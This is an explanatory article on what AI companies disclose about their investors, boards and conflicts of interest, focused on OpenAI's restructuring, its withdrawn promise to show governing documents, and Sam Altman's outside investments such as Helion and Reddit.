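# What AI companies disclose about their investors, boards and conflicts of interest, and why updates need dates and reasons

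## What there is to disclose about an AI company's owners, board and conflicts

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Many labs have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers the lab tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. This policy is a promise that the company may not keep if it changes hands, replaces its directors or runs short of money. Corporate disclosure is the information a company gives out about who owns it, who sits on its board and which of these people stand to gain from its decisions. Outsiders need this information to judge whether the people who made a safety promise are free to keep it.

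### How ownership reaches a safety decision

Many US companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board runs the company or oversees those who do. Shareholders with votes elect the directors, and a majority of the votes is usually enough to remove a director at any time, with or without cause. The officers, including the chief executive, are chosen by the board or through a procedure in the bylaws. The chief executive can keep, reword or drop a safety commitment unless the board or a law prevents it. An investor with enough votes to choose the directors can therefore get a costly commitment dropped without persuading the safety team.

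A company's charter can change who elects its directors. A share class is a type of stock with its own voting rights and claims on profit, and Delaware allows a charter to give one class the right to elect particular directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of Anthropic's directors.

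Investors can also put pressure on a company without having any votes. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim recounts that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2024 but had no seat on the board of the nonprofit that then controlled it. Late that year, other investors supplied $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Even a complete list of its shareholders and directors would not have included that condition, so an account of who influences a lab should cover the terms of its large financings.

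### Stakes, votes and the owner behind the name

An economic stake is a claim on a company's profits and value, while a vote is a say in who sits on the board. Suppose a company issues 80 shares with one vote each and 20 shares with ten votes each. Whoever owns the 20 shares collects 20% of any dividend and casts 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%.

SpaceX, the rocket company that acquired xAI, has share classes of this kind. Its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, came out on May 20, 2026. investingLive (2026) reported that Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares ten, and that Musk owned 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, giving him 85.1% of all votes. A month earlier, The Next Web (2026) had put his economic stake at about 42% and his share of the votes at about 79%. Either share of the votes is enough for Musk to decide every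 board election. He is also chief executive and chair of the board, as Fortune (2026) noted, so he has authority over xAI's safety commitments both as controlling shareholder and as head of the company.

A shareholder listed on a company's register may have no real interest in the shares. KMK Law's *SEC Amendments Exchange Act Registration* gives the example of a broker, who is often listed on behalf of many clients. The clients are the beneficial owners. Laws define this term differently. The US securities rule, set out in *Determination of beneficial owner* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers anyone who directly or indirectly has or shares the power to vote or sell a share, or has the right to acquire one within sixty days. The definition does not include entitlement to profit, so in principle a person could receive most of the gain from a holding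 in a lab and not count as a beneficial owner. A lab that names its beneficial owners should also state which definition it used.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofit parents

Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider the interests of outsiders only if doing so helps the stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Its directors must balance that purpose, the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose purpose, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ..."

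The duty is less strict than it sounds, because under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so poor that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A Delaware court relied on this safe harbor in July 2026, in the state's first ruling on public benefit corporations, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

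Members of the public whom the purpose is meant to benefit cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, 2% would be about $10 billion of stock. If OpenAI were listed, the threshold would fall to $2 million.

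The legal form doesn't guarantee outsiders much information either. The Delaware statute requires a statement to stockholders at least every two years, and the company can withhold it from everyone else unless its charter or bylaws provide otherwise. This is weaker than the duty Ebrahim describes, which is to issue an annual benefit report to shareholders and the public.

A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit organisation that controls a for-profit company, and OpenAI has one. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and can replace them at any time. The Foundation had this power even though it held only 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Ebrahim argues that the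 nonprofit board has in effect given up nearly three quarters of its control, but this treats the Foundation's share of the equity as its share of control. By OpenAI's account, the Foundation kept the power to appoint every director.

Ebrahim's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that almost the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. At the restructuring, the only Foundation director not on the company's board was Zico Kolter, chair of the Foundation's safety and security committee. OpenAI committed to having a second director leave the company's board within a year. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. OpenAI presents this as a way to align long-term incentives, but it also gives the Foundation a financial interest in the growth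 of the company it has the power to restrain.

### Conflicts of interest and what directors do about them

A person has a conflict of interest when a decision they make for the company could also serve a separate interest of theirs. Musk's position at SpaceX is an example, because the company's charter leaves its chief executive free to run competing businesses. A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and one of its directors, executives, large shareholders or their families, such as a lab buying electricity from a firm its chief executive partly owns. Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of a conflict. In the electricity example, the chief executive would take no part in the negotiation or the vote.

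An independent director is, roughly, one who neither works for the company nor has other significant ties to it. OpenAI describes everyone it lists on the Foundation's board as independent except Sam Altman, the chief executive. An independent director can still have a conflict over a particular decision. For example, a bank's chief executive could serve as an independent director of a lab for years and then have a conflict when the lab chooses a bank to sell its shares. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI added the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards in July 2026. Neither appointment is a conflict in itself. Delaware law uses a separate term, "disinterested", for a director who has no material interest in the deal at hand and no material relationship with anyone who does.

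The Delaware Code allows a director with a conflict of interest to help negotiate a deal and vote for it. Nobody can win damages from the director over the conflict if the other directors know the material facts and a majority of the disinterested ones approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. This protection does not require the facts to be disclosed to the public.

Under another provision, which matters more for safety, owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict when the board weighs profit against the public purpose, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. A director whose fortune depends on a product launch can therefore vote on whether to delay it for more safety tests, and the shareholding alone is not a legal ground for recusal. The rule has a sensible basis, since directors commonly own stock in the companies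 they serve and a stricter rule might leave few of them able to vote. But it also means that a lab's directors can be described as having "no conflicts" when they have a very large financial interest in the outcome.

### Private and listed companies

How much of this the public can find out depends mostly on whether a company's shares trade on a stock exchange. *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out a public company's duties. The company must file annual and quarterly reports and must also report certain events, often within four business days. These include a new director, a chief executive's departure, a change of control and an amendment to the charter. Anyone can read the filings online as soon as the SEC receives them. Holders of more than 5% of a share class must file their own reports,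 as Hodgson Russ' *SEC Reporting Obligations under Section 13 of the Exchange Act* describes.

A private company generally files none of this until it lists its shares, as Cooley GO explains. Size makes little difference once a company has more than $10 million in assets. Above that level, it must begin reporting when one class of its stock has 2,000 registered holders, or 500 who are not "accredited" (broadly, wealthy or professional) investors. Staff who received their shares under a pay plan do not count. OpenAI could therefore pass a valuation of $500 billion without having to publish a list of its owners under these rules.

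Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to companies that went public long ago. Most of the other leading labs stayed private until 2026, largely because private investors kept supplying enough money. One investor, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI in late 2025. Kelleher and Hall (2022) complained in *The SEC Must Stop Bleeding Public Markets Dry* that ever wider exemptions from securities law were moving fundraising into a market that is "dark, mostly unregulated." They wrote for Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, but the labs fit their description well.

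Costs then grew, and SpaceX, including xAI, lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the attraction of a listing is that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets." SpaceX sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on April 1. Anthropic did the same on June 1 and listed later in the year.

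OpenAI has held back from an IPO. Altman said in September that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*), and in November its president, Greg Brockman, expected it to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Friar has described OpenAI as already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company," but the example Friar gave was how it measures revenue, which does not show that it publishes what a listed company would.

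### Facts, rules and events

An AI company can disclose three kinds of information about its governance, and it can disclose one kind in detail while withholding another.

| Kind | Example | Listed US company | Private US company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who holds the shares and the votes | Must publish large holders and insiders | Generally no duty |
| Rules | How the board approves deals with insiders | Must describe its policy | Generally no duty |
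| Events | A director leaves, or the charter changes | Must report, often within four business days | Generally no duty |

The federal rule on related-party deals, the eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, covers owners, boards and conflicts of interest. A listed company must describe such deals above $120,000, explain its policy for approving them, and identify any deal where it did not follow the policy. The rule does not require a list of recusals, so the public may never learn of a recusal that was handled properly.

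Facts about an AI company go out of date. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion as of the October 2025 restructuring. By December 2026 the nonprofit had $167 billion, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The older figure is not misleading, because OpenAI dated it. Rules stay current for longer, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows them without a record of events. If a lab has a recusal policy but no record of anyone's recusal, there may have been no conflicts, or nobody may have applied the policy.

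Events are the easiest of the three to hide, since a company can replace a document without any sign that an earlier version existed. OpenAI's nonprofit used to say in its tax forms that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In the form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, the mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." Ebrahim takes the change as a signal that profit now ranks above safety. That may be right, but OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses its mission elsewhere, and we can't tell from the new wording alone why the old wording was dropped. If OpenAI had given a reason, critics could at least have checked it against the company's later conduct.

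Every case of this kind raises the questions of whether the company dated the change, whether it gave a reason, and who found out first. The tax forms show only that the mission statement changed between two annual filings. Ebrahim's account contains no explanation from OpenAI. Apart from a few specialist outlets, it was a professor reading a tax form who brought the missing word to public notice.

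## OpenAI's withdrawn promise to show its governing documents

WIRED's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024) reports that, from its founding, the OpenAI nonprofit said in its US tax forms that any member of the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. WIRED asked for them in December 2023, a month after the nonprofit's board fired and then reinstated Altman. OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and sent only a narrow financial statement.

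An organisation's charter and bylaws set out who chooses the directors and how many of them must agree to dismiss a chief executive. Its conflict rules set out when a director must stay out of a decision. Anyone trying to understand the firing would have wanted to read these documents.

### What the tax form requires

Most tax-exempt organisations in the US must file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under the IRS instructions, they must make the whole return public, apart from some details about contributors. They must also let people inspect their original application for tax exemption. In October 2024, the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* drew on OpenAI's 2016 application and reported that the nonprofit's early assets included a $10 million loan from Altman.

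For the documents WIRED wanted, the filer only has to describe "whether (and if so, how)" it made its governing documents, conflict policy and financial statements available during the tax year. According to the IRS's draft *2008 Form 990 Core (Parts VI) Instructions* (2008), every filer must answer the questions in this part of the form, even though tax law may not require the policies they cover. The accounting firm Kahn Litwin tells nonprofits that a "no" on this line is as acceptable as a "yes", although it treats the form's questions about internal policies as a guide to best practice.

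Tax law therefore did not require OpenAI to make the offer or to keep it open. OpenAI answered "Documents available upon request" on its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for both 2021 and 2022. On the 2023 return, which Altman signed on November 13, 2024, the answer became "No documents available to the public except as required by law." The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, repeated this answer for 2024. It gave no reason on the 2023 or 2024 return, and the form does not require one.

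The form is also a slow way to announce a change, because the question covers only the tax year. OpenAI had an extension until November 15, 2023, to file its return for 2022. Anyone who looked up the newest return during the board crisis later that month would have found, at best, an accurate account of 2022. If OpenAI had withdrawn the offer in January 2023, it could have waited until November 2024, 22 months later, to report that on the form.

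### OpenAI's reply and the missing accounts

Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reported a reply from OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, that the policy had changed since 2022 and that OpenAI now followed the industry's practice of not handing out internal documents.

Kahn Litwin's advice suggests that the refusal was normal for a nonprofit. Common practice is a reason never to offer the documents, but OpenAI had offered them for years, and Felix's reply does not explain why it stopped when it did. Without an exact date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed the policy well before the board crisis or only when a journalist asked.

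The financial statement that WIRED received left out most of OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit's accounts were tiny compared with those of the businesses it controlled. In 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, the nonprofit reported revenue of $44,485. The tax form adds little about those businesses, since the IRS generally asks about the governance of the filer only, not of related organisations. On its returns for 2023 and 2024, OpenAI listed the companies under the nonprofit but not the percentage it owned of each.

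The return for 2023 eventually listed everyone who had served on the board that year. Nine people were directors at the start of the year. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left between February and May, so the board had six members, including Altman, when it fired him. At the end of the year it had three: Adam D'Angelo, who had served throughout, and two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. OpenAI gave the exact date of each arrival and departure but no reason for any of them.

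The same return shows that the nonprofit's only members are its directors, and that the members elect the directors. The board therefore chooses its own successors, and no shareholder or outside body has a vote. The bylaws would have shown this a year earlier.

### How the restructuring became public

When OpenAI refused WIRED's request, it was approaching a much larger change. Fortune (2025) reported in May that OpenAI had spent more than a year trying to turn its business into an independent for-profit company, at first quietly and then in public as details leaked. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, in response to news of the plan. OpenAI did not publish its proposal until December. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan, described the proposed structure as an ordinary public benefit corporation alongside a separate charity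 with no explicit connection to AI safety.

Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had the power to challenge the deal. Members of the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation over its purpose, but a state attorney general can act for a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". On May 5, 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

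Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page defence of the revised plan, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It became public because Orson Aguilar, a leader of the California nonprofits that had petitioned Bonta, forwarded it to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. The letter settled an open question by stating that the nonprofit would be able to remove the new company's directors "at any time, for any reason."

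The lawyers also confirmed that OpenAI's recent investors had made their funding conditional on changes to its structure. Obsolete reported that SoftBank could take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring did not go ahead. SoftBank's finance chief responded to the May announcement by telling investors that "nothing has really changed." That comment is a reason to doubt that keeping the nonprofit in control hurt investors much.

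The letter mentions conflicts of interest but gives few details. Microsoft held a nonvoting observer's seat on the nonprofit's board for less than a year before giving it up in July 2024. According to the lawyers, its observer stayed out of any part of a meeting that could create a conflict, but they did not say how often this happened, when, or on what topics. They also listed a "strengthened conflict of interest policy" among the reforms that followed the board crisis, without describing what OpenAI had strengthened.

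### Who appoints and removes the directors

Both states accepted the revised plan in October 2025 and published their conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the more detailed of the two documents. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares called Class N. While the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or amend its governance guidelines. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares if it chooses.

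A reader would need the company's charter to settle two further points. The parties used the word "sole" for the power to appoint directors but not for the power to remove them, so other stockholders may be able to remove a director. The Foundation must approve most new shares that carry a vote on directors, but its approval isn't required for Class B stock issued in an acquisition, and the memorandum doesn't specify what votes Class B stock carries.

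The most important change for safety between May and October was to the directors' duties. In the May letter, OpenAI's lawyers described the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Under the October terms, directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation also keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reported that Page Hedley, a former employee who had helped lead the campaign against the plan, called these terms "silver linings."

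OpenAI's own account gives few details of the negotiation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) wrote that OpenAI had made "several changes as a result of those discussions" with the attorneys general, but did not list them. The safety exception appears to be one, but readers can identify it only by comparing the published terms with a letter that OpenAI never released.

Most of the continuing disclosure goes to the attorneys general. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice, with all material facts, before it agrees to:

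- a change of control of the company
- a new mission
- weaker rights for the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of the state.

This list omits the safety exception. Delaware's broader condition requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which would presumably cover an attempt to remove the exception. California also receives the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, and can meet senior people from the company every quarter. The public gets a yearly report on the company's progress toward its mission, which is more than Delaware's statute requires. But the agreement requires only that OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules be "robust", and does not require OpenAI to publish them.

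Critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. Experts told CalMatters (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025) that there were numerous ways for the company to end up in charge. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did use its strongest power when it fired Altman, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him. He was chief executive again within two weeks, and three of the four directors who had opposed him left the board. A legal power to dismiss executives is worth less if the staff can force the board to reverse its decision.

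### The people on the boards

In June 2026, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors. The backgrounds of most of them appear in the letter to Bonta.

| Director | Background |
|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation |
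| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners and a senior BlackRock executive |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony |

OpenAI added the two bank chiefs, Vélez and Vince, in July. Directors' job titles help readers guess where a conflict might arise. For instance, Ogunlesi's firm invests in infrastructure, and OpenAI needs a lot of it. But readers can't tell from the titles whether OpenAI does business with a director's firm or how the board would handle such dealings.

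Summers was on the May 2025 list but not on this one. OpenAI's page did not show when anyone joined or left, so a person relying on it alone would not learn when or why Summers left. The page also did not identify the second director who was due to leave the company's board by October 28, 2026, and serve only on the Foundation's.

### What happened to the stakes

Microsoft endorsed the restructuring in a joint statement with OpenAI (2025) on the day OpenAI announced it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Gives Microsoft 27% Stake, Completes For-Profit Shift* (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% share at about $135 billion, which implies that the 47% held by current and former employees and other investors was worth about $235 billion. OpenAI did not disclose how much of that 47% belonged to staff and how much to investors, or name any of the holders. An investor in that group could own a tenth of the company,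 or about $50 billion of stock, without being named.

These percentages and the Foundation's 26% were the latest on OpenAI's page in June 2026, which labeled them "as of the closing." They may well be out of date. If a company sells new shares equal to a tenth of its existing ones, a holder of 26% who buys none of them ends up with 23.6%. The New York Times later gave a figure of $167 billion for the Foundation, but to work out its current percentage from that, a reader would also need the company's value on the same date and the size of the Foundation's other assets.

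A reader who wants to know who profits from OpenAI today therefore needs newer figures. Old figures are less of a problem for working out who controls it, because the Foundation appoints directors through its Class N shares rather than through its percentage of the equity.

### What a reader could have known in 2022, 2024 and 2026

OpenAI released some of this information freely. The rest came out through journalists, critics and state officials.

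| Information | How it came out | Date given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to show documents | Voluntary answer to a compulsory question | Tax year | None |
| Withdrawal of the offer | A journalist's request, then the return for 2023 | "Since 2022" | Industry practice |
| Board changes in 2023 | News coverage, then the compulsory tax return | Exact days | None on the return |
| Plan to end nonprofit control | Leaks, then OpenAI's announcement | December 2024 | Need for capital |
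| Decision to keep nonprofit control | OpenAI's announcement, under legal pressure | May 5, 2025 | Talks with officials and civic leaders |
| Power to remove the company's directors | A letter that a critic passed to the press | May 15, 2025 | Keeping the company under nonprofit control |
| Safety exception and notice rules | Conditions set by two attorneys general | October 2025 | Putting the mission first |
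| Stakes | Announcements by OpenAI and Microsoft | October 28, 2025 | For the restructuring as a whole |

In 2022, the tax returns showed that the nonprofit governed all of OpenAI, but not what share of the business it owned. OpenAI still offered to show its bylaws and conflict rules. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would have honoured that offer, since the only request on record is WIRED's, which OpenAI refused.

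By the end of 2024, the public knew, mostly from journalists, that OpenAI had withdrawn its offer to show its governing documents and wanted to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI confirmed the new policy on documents in its tax return for 2023, ten months after WIRED had reported it.

A reader in 2026 knows much more about who controls OpenAI, including who appoints the company's directors, which decisions need the Foundation's consent and what the main stakes were in October 2025. OpenAI would probably have published far less if two state officials had not been able to challenge the deal. The officials' conditions are also dated and specific enough for an outsider to notice if OpenAI breaks one.

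In 2022, OpenAI offered to show its conflict-of-interest policy to anyone who asked. Its tax return for 2024 doesn't include the policy or the number of conflicts that directors have declared, but it describes the procedure more fully than OpenAI did in earlier years. OpenAI used to write only that the secretary sent everyone an annual reminder. On the 2024 return, it reported that directors and officers fill in a disclosure form every year and that the board's audit committee oversees the process.

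## Sam Altman's outside investments

OpenAI has not published its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can judge it only by how the company has handled particular conflicts. Most of the public evidence concerns Altman. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, he holds no direct equity in OpenAI and earned a salary of $66,000 there in 2024. His wealth is in stakes in hundreds of startups. He began acquiring them at Y Combinator, a program that funds and advises young companies, which he ran before OpenAI. He has also pledged startup shares to JPMorgan as security for a line of credit, which he has used to invest further.

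Altman owns no OpenAI stock, but his outside investments can still create conflicts of interest. A chief executive with shares in OpenAI would lose money if the company made a bad deal, while one with shares in a supplier could gain from the same deal. Altman's largest known holding is in an energy company, and OpenAI needs more energy as it trains and runs larger models, so slowing down for safety reasons could cost him money.

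### What the 2023 board did not know

When the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Some directors felt they knew too little about his startups to tell how he might gain from deals he was making for OpenAI, according to Business Today. Former directors later testified that they had removed him over concerns about his honesty and candor and over his "resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

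The most specific complaint is about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI uses to invest in other companies. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats after the firing, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, reported her remarks and added that Altman had given up control of the fund in April 2024, about five months after the firing.

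Both things Toner described could be true, because a fund's legal owner does not necessarily receive its profits. Toner's account therefore doesn't show that Altman made money from the fund. But a fund's legal owner can usually decide who manages it, so the directors still needed to know who the owner was.

OpenAI replied that it was "disappointed" in Toner and cited an outside review, conducted after the crisis, which concluded that the board did not act out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. This list doesn't mention Altman's investments or the fund, so the reply, as Meyer reported it, didn't answer Toner's charge. The new board also created an audit committee and tightened the conflict policy. That suggests the new directors saw a weakness in the old arrangements, although boards often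 tighten their rules after a crisis, whatever the cause.

The old board knew about some of Altman's interests. His backing of Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion startup, was public by May 2023, when Fortune (2023) covered Microsoft's agreement to buy electricity from it. Altman has also testified that he brought up Helion with OpenAI's board in late 2022. The directors' complaint makes more sense if it was about his other investments.

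In December 2023, Fortune (2023) used a freedom-of-information request to show that the University of Michigan's endowment had put money into OpenAI, OpenAI's venture fund and Altman's personal venture firm, Hydrazine. Altman was therefore raising money from institutions for his own firm while running OpenAI. An investor who wanted a place in OpenAI's next funding round might think it wise to back Hydrazine too. This possible incentive is a reason to disclose such overlaps, but it is not evidence that Michigan invested for that reason.

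### Which companies overlap with OpenAI

In June 2024, the Wall Street Journal published *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, which valued his holdings at $2.8 billion or more, according to Quartz. Business Standard (2025), also citing the Journal, reported that his holdings included over 400 companies.

Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, tried to work out which of these companies mattered to OpenAI. On June 18, 2025, they released "The OpenAI Files", a compilation from more than 200 sources. Sacha Haworth, director of the Tech Oversight Project, accused Altman of "self-dealing", or using a position of trust to enrich oneself, in the group's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Nolan (2025) noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that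 much of the material had already appeared in the press. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

The watchdogs had to guess at Altman's portfolio. The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* listed six of the companies whose business the watchdogs thought overlapped with OpenAI's: Helion, Reddit, Stripe, Retro Biosciences, Rewind AI and Rain AI.

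Part of this guess became checkable eleven months later because of a lawsuit. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, sued OpenAI and Altman over its shift from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. On May 12, 2026, his lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had held stakes. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported their values as of December 31, 2025:

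- Helion, about $1.7 billion
- Stripe, a payments company, $633 million
- Retro Biosciences, which works on slowing aging, $258 million
- Cerebras, a chip maker, $3.2 million
- Reddit, nothing, because Altman had sold the stake by then.

The other four were Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio. The court's list had four of the six companies that The Verge named, including all the large holdings, but not Rewind or Rain. Altman may have sold those two stakes, or the companies may never have completed a deal with OpenAI, and an outsider can't tell which.

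The value of each of Altman's stakes matters as much as the company's name. Without the values, Cerebras would look like the most serious conflict on the list, because OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with it. But Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million, so he would have gained only another $3.2 million if the deal had doubled the company's value. He would have gained more than $1.6 billion if Helion's value had doubled, although Helion had not yet sold OpenAI any electricity.

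### Helion, step by step

Helion is trying to produce electricity from nuclear fusion, which no company has yet shown it can do commercially. Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021. He once told MIT Technology Review that he had put "all my liquid net worth" into Helion and Retro, according to Fortune (2024). At the trial, he confirmed that he owned roughly a third of Helion, GeekWire reported.

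Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed an agreement about future energy in 2024. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. OpenAI has never received power from Helion, and Altman described the agreement as an opportunity to buy some later.

Altman later proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a $1 billion funding round for Helion, according to the Journal's April 2026 investigation. Helion was short of cash and had fallen behind on its promises of a technical breakthrough. The round would have raised its valuation from $5.4 billion to around $35 billion, making Altman's own stake worth roughly $10 billion on paper.

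Altman stayed out of the formal decision, and OpenAI declined to invest in Helion. Some employees who reviewed the proposal doubted Helion's technology would work. Others avoided the internal chat channel set up to discuss it because they feared their messages might end up in court. Altman had also asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, personally handled the resulting deal.

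Altman left Helion's board on March 23, 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026) reported his explanation that being both OpenAI's CEO and a Helion board member had become untenable as the companies began to explore working together "at significant scale". He said he would keep his financial interest in Helion and take no part in negotiations. He had also left the board of Oklo, a nuclear startup, in 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*.

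OpenAI then obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. This appears to be the March 2026 agreement that Altman said in court he knew about, but not in detail. Helion has cited the contract in talks with prospective investors.

In June 2026, Thrive Capital, an OpenAI investor with close ties to Altman, led a round that valued Helion at $15.5 billion. *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, valued Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more after that round. The article is sensational in tone, but the figure is plausible for someone who owned about a third of Helion before new investors came in.

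| Date | Event | Where it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Altman asks OpenAI's board to explore a deal | His testimony, May 2026 |
| First half of 2024 | The companies discuss a power deal without Altman | Wall Street Journal, June 2024 |
| Not reported | Altman proposes that OpenAI invest $500 million | Wall Street Journal, April 2026 |
| December 31, 2025 | His stake is worth about $1.7 billion | Court exhibit, May 2026 |
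| March 23, 2026 | He leaves Helion's board | His own post, the same day |

Altman's departure from Helion's board is the only one of these five that he announced and explained at the time. People can test the reason he gave. If chairing Helion and running OpenAI were incompatible once the companies were discussing a large deal, it is fair to ask why the roles were compatible in 2024, when the companies signed a smaller one. Altman might answer that the size of the deal made the difference. A critic might reply that he had spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power while he chaired an energy company.

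### What "recused" covered

When Molo asked Altman what his recusal from Helion had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." Under that definition, he could propose a deal, recommend it to the board and suggest that OpenAI invest $500 million without breaching his recusal. Most people who read in 2024 that Altman had recused himself from the Helion talks probably assumed the recusal was stricter.

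In May 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay Reddit for content to use in ChatGPT and other products. Molo valued the deal at $200 million. Altman and entities he controlled owned 7.6% of Reddit, which made him its third-largest outside shareholder, according to *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich*. A 7.6% share of $200 million is about $15 million, so he had a reason to want OpenAI to pay more.

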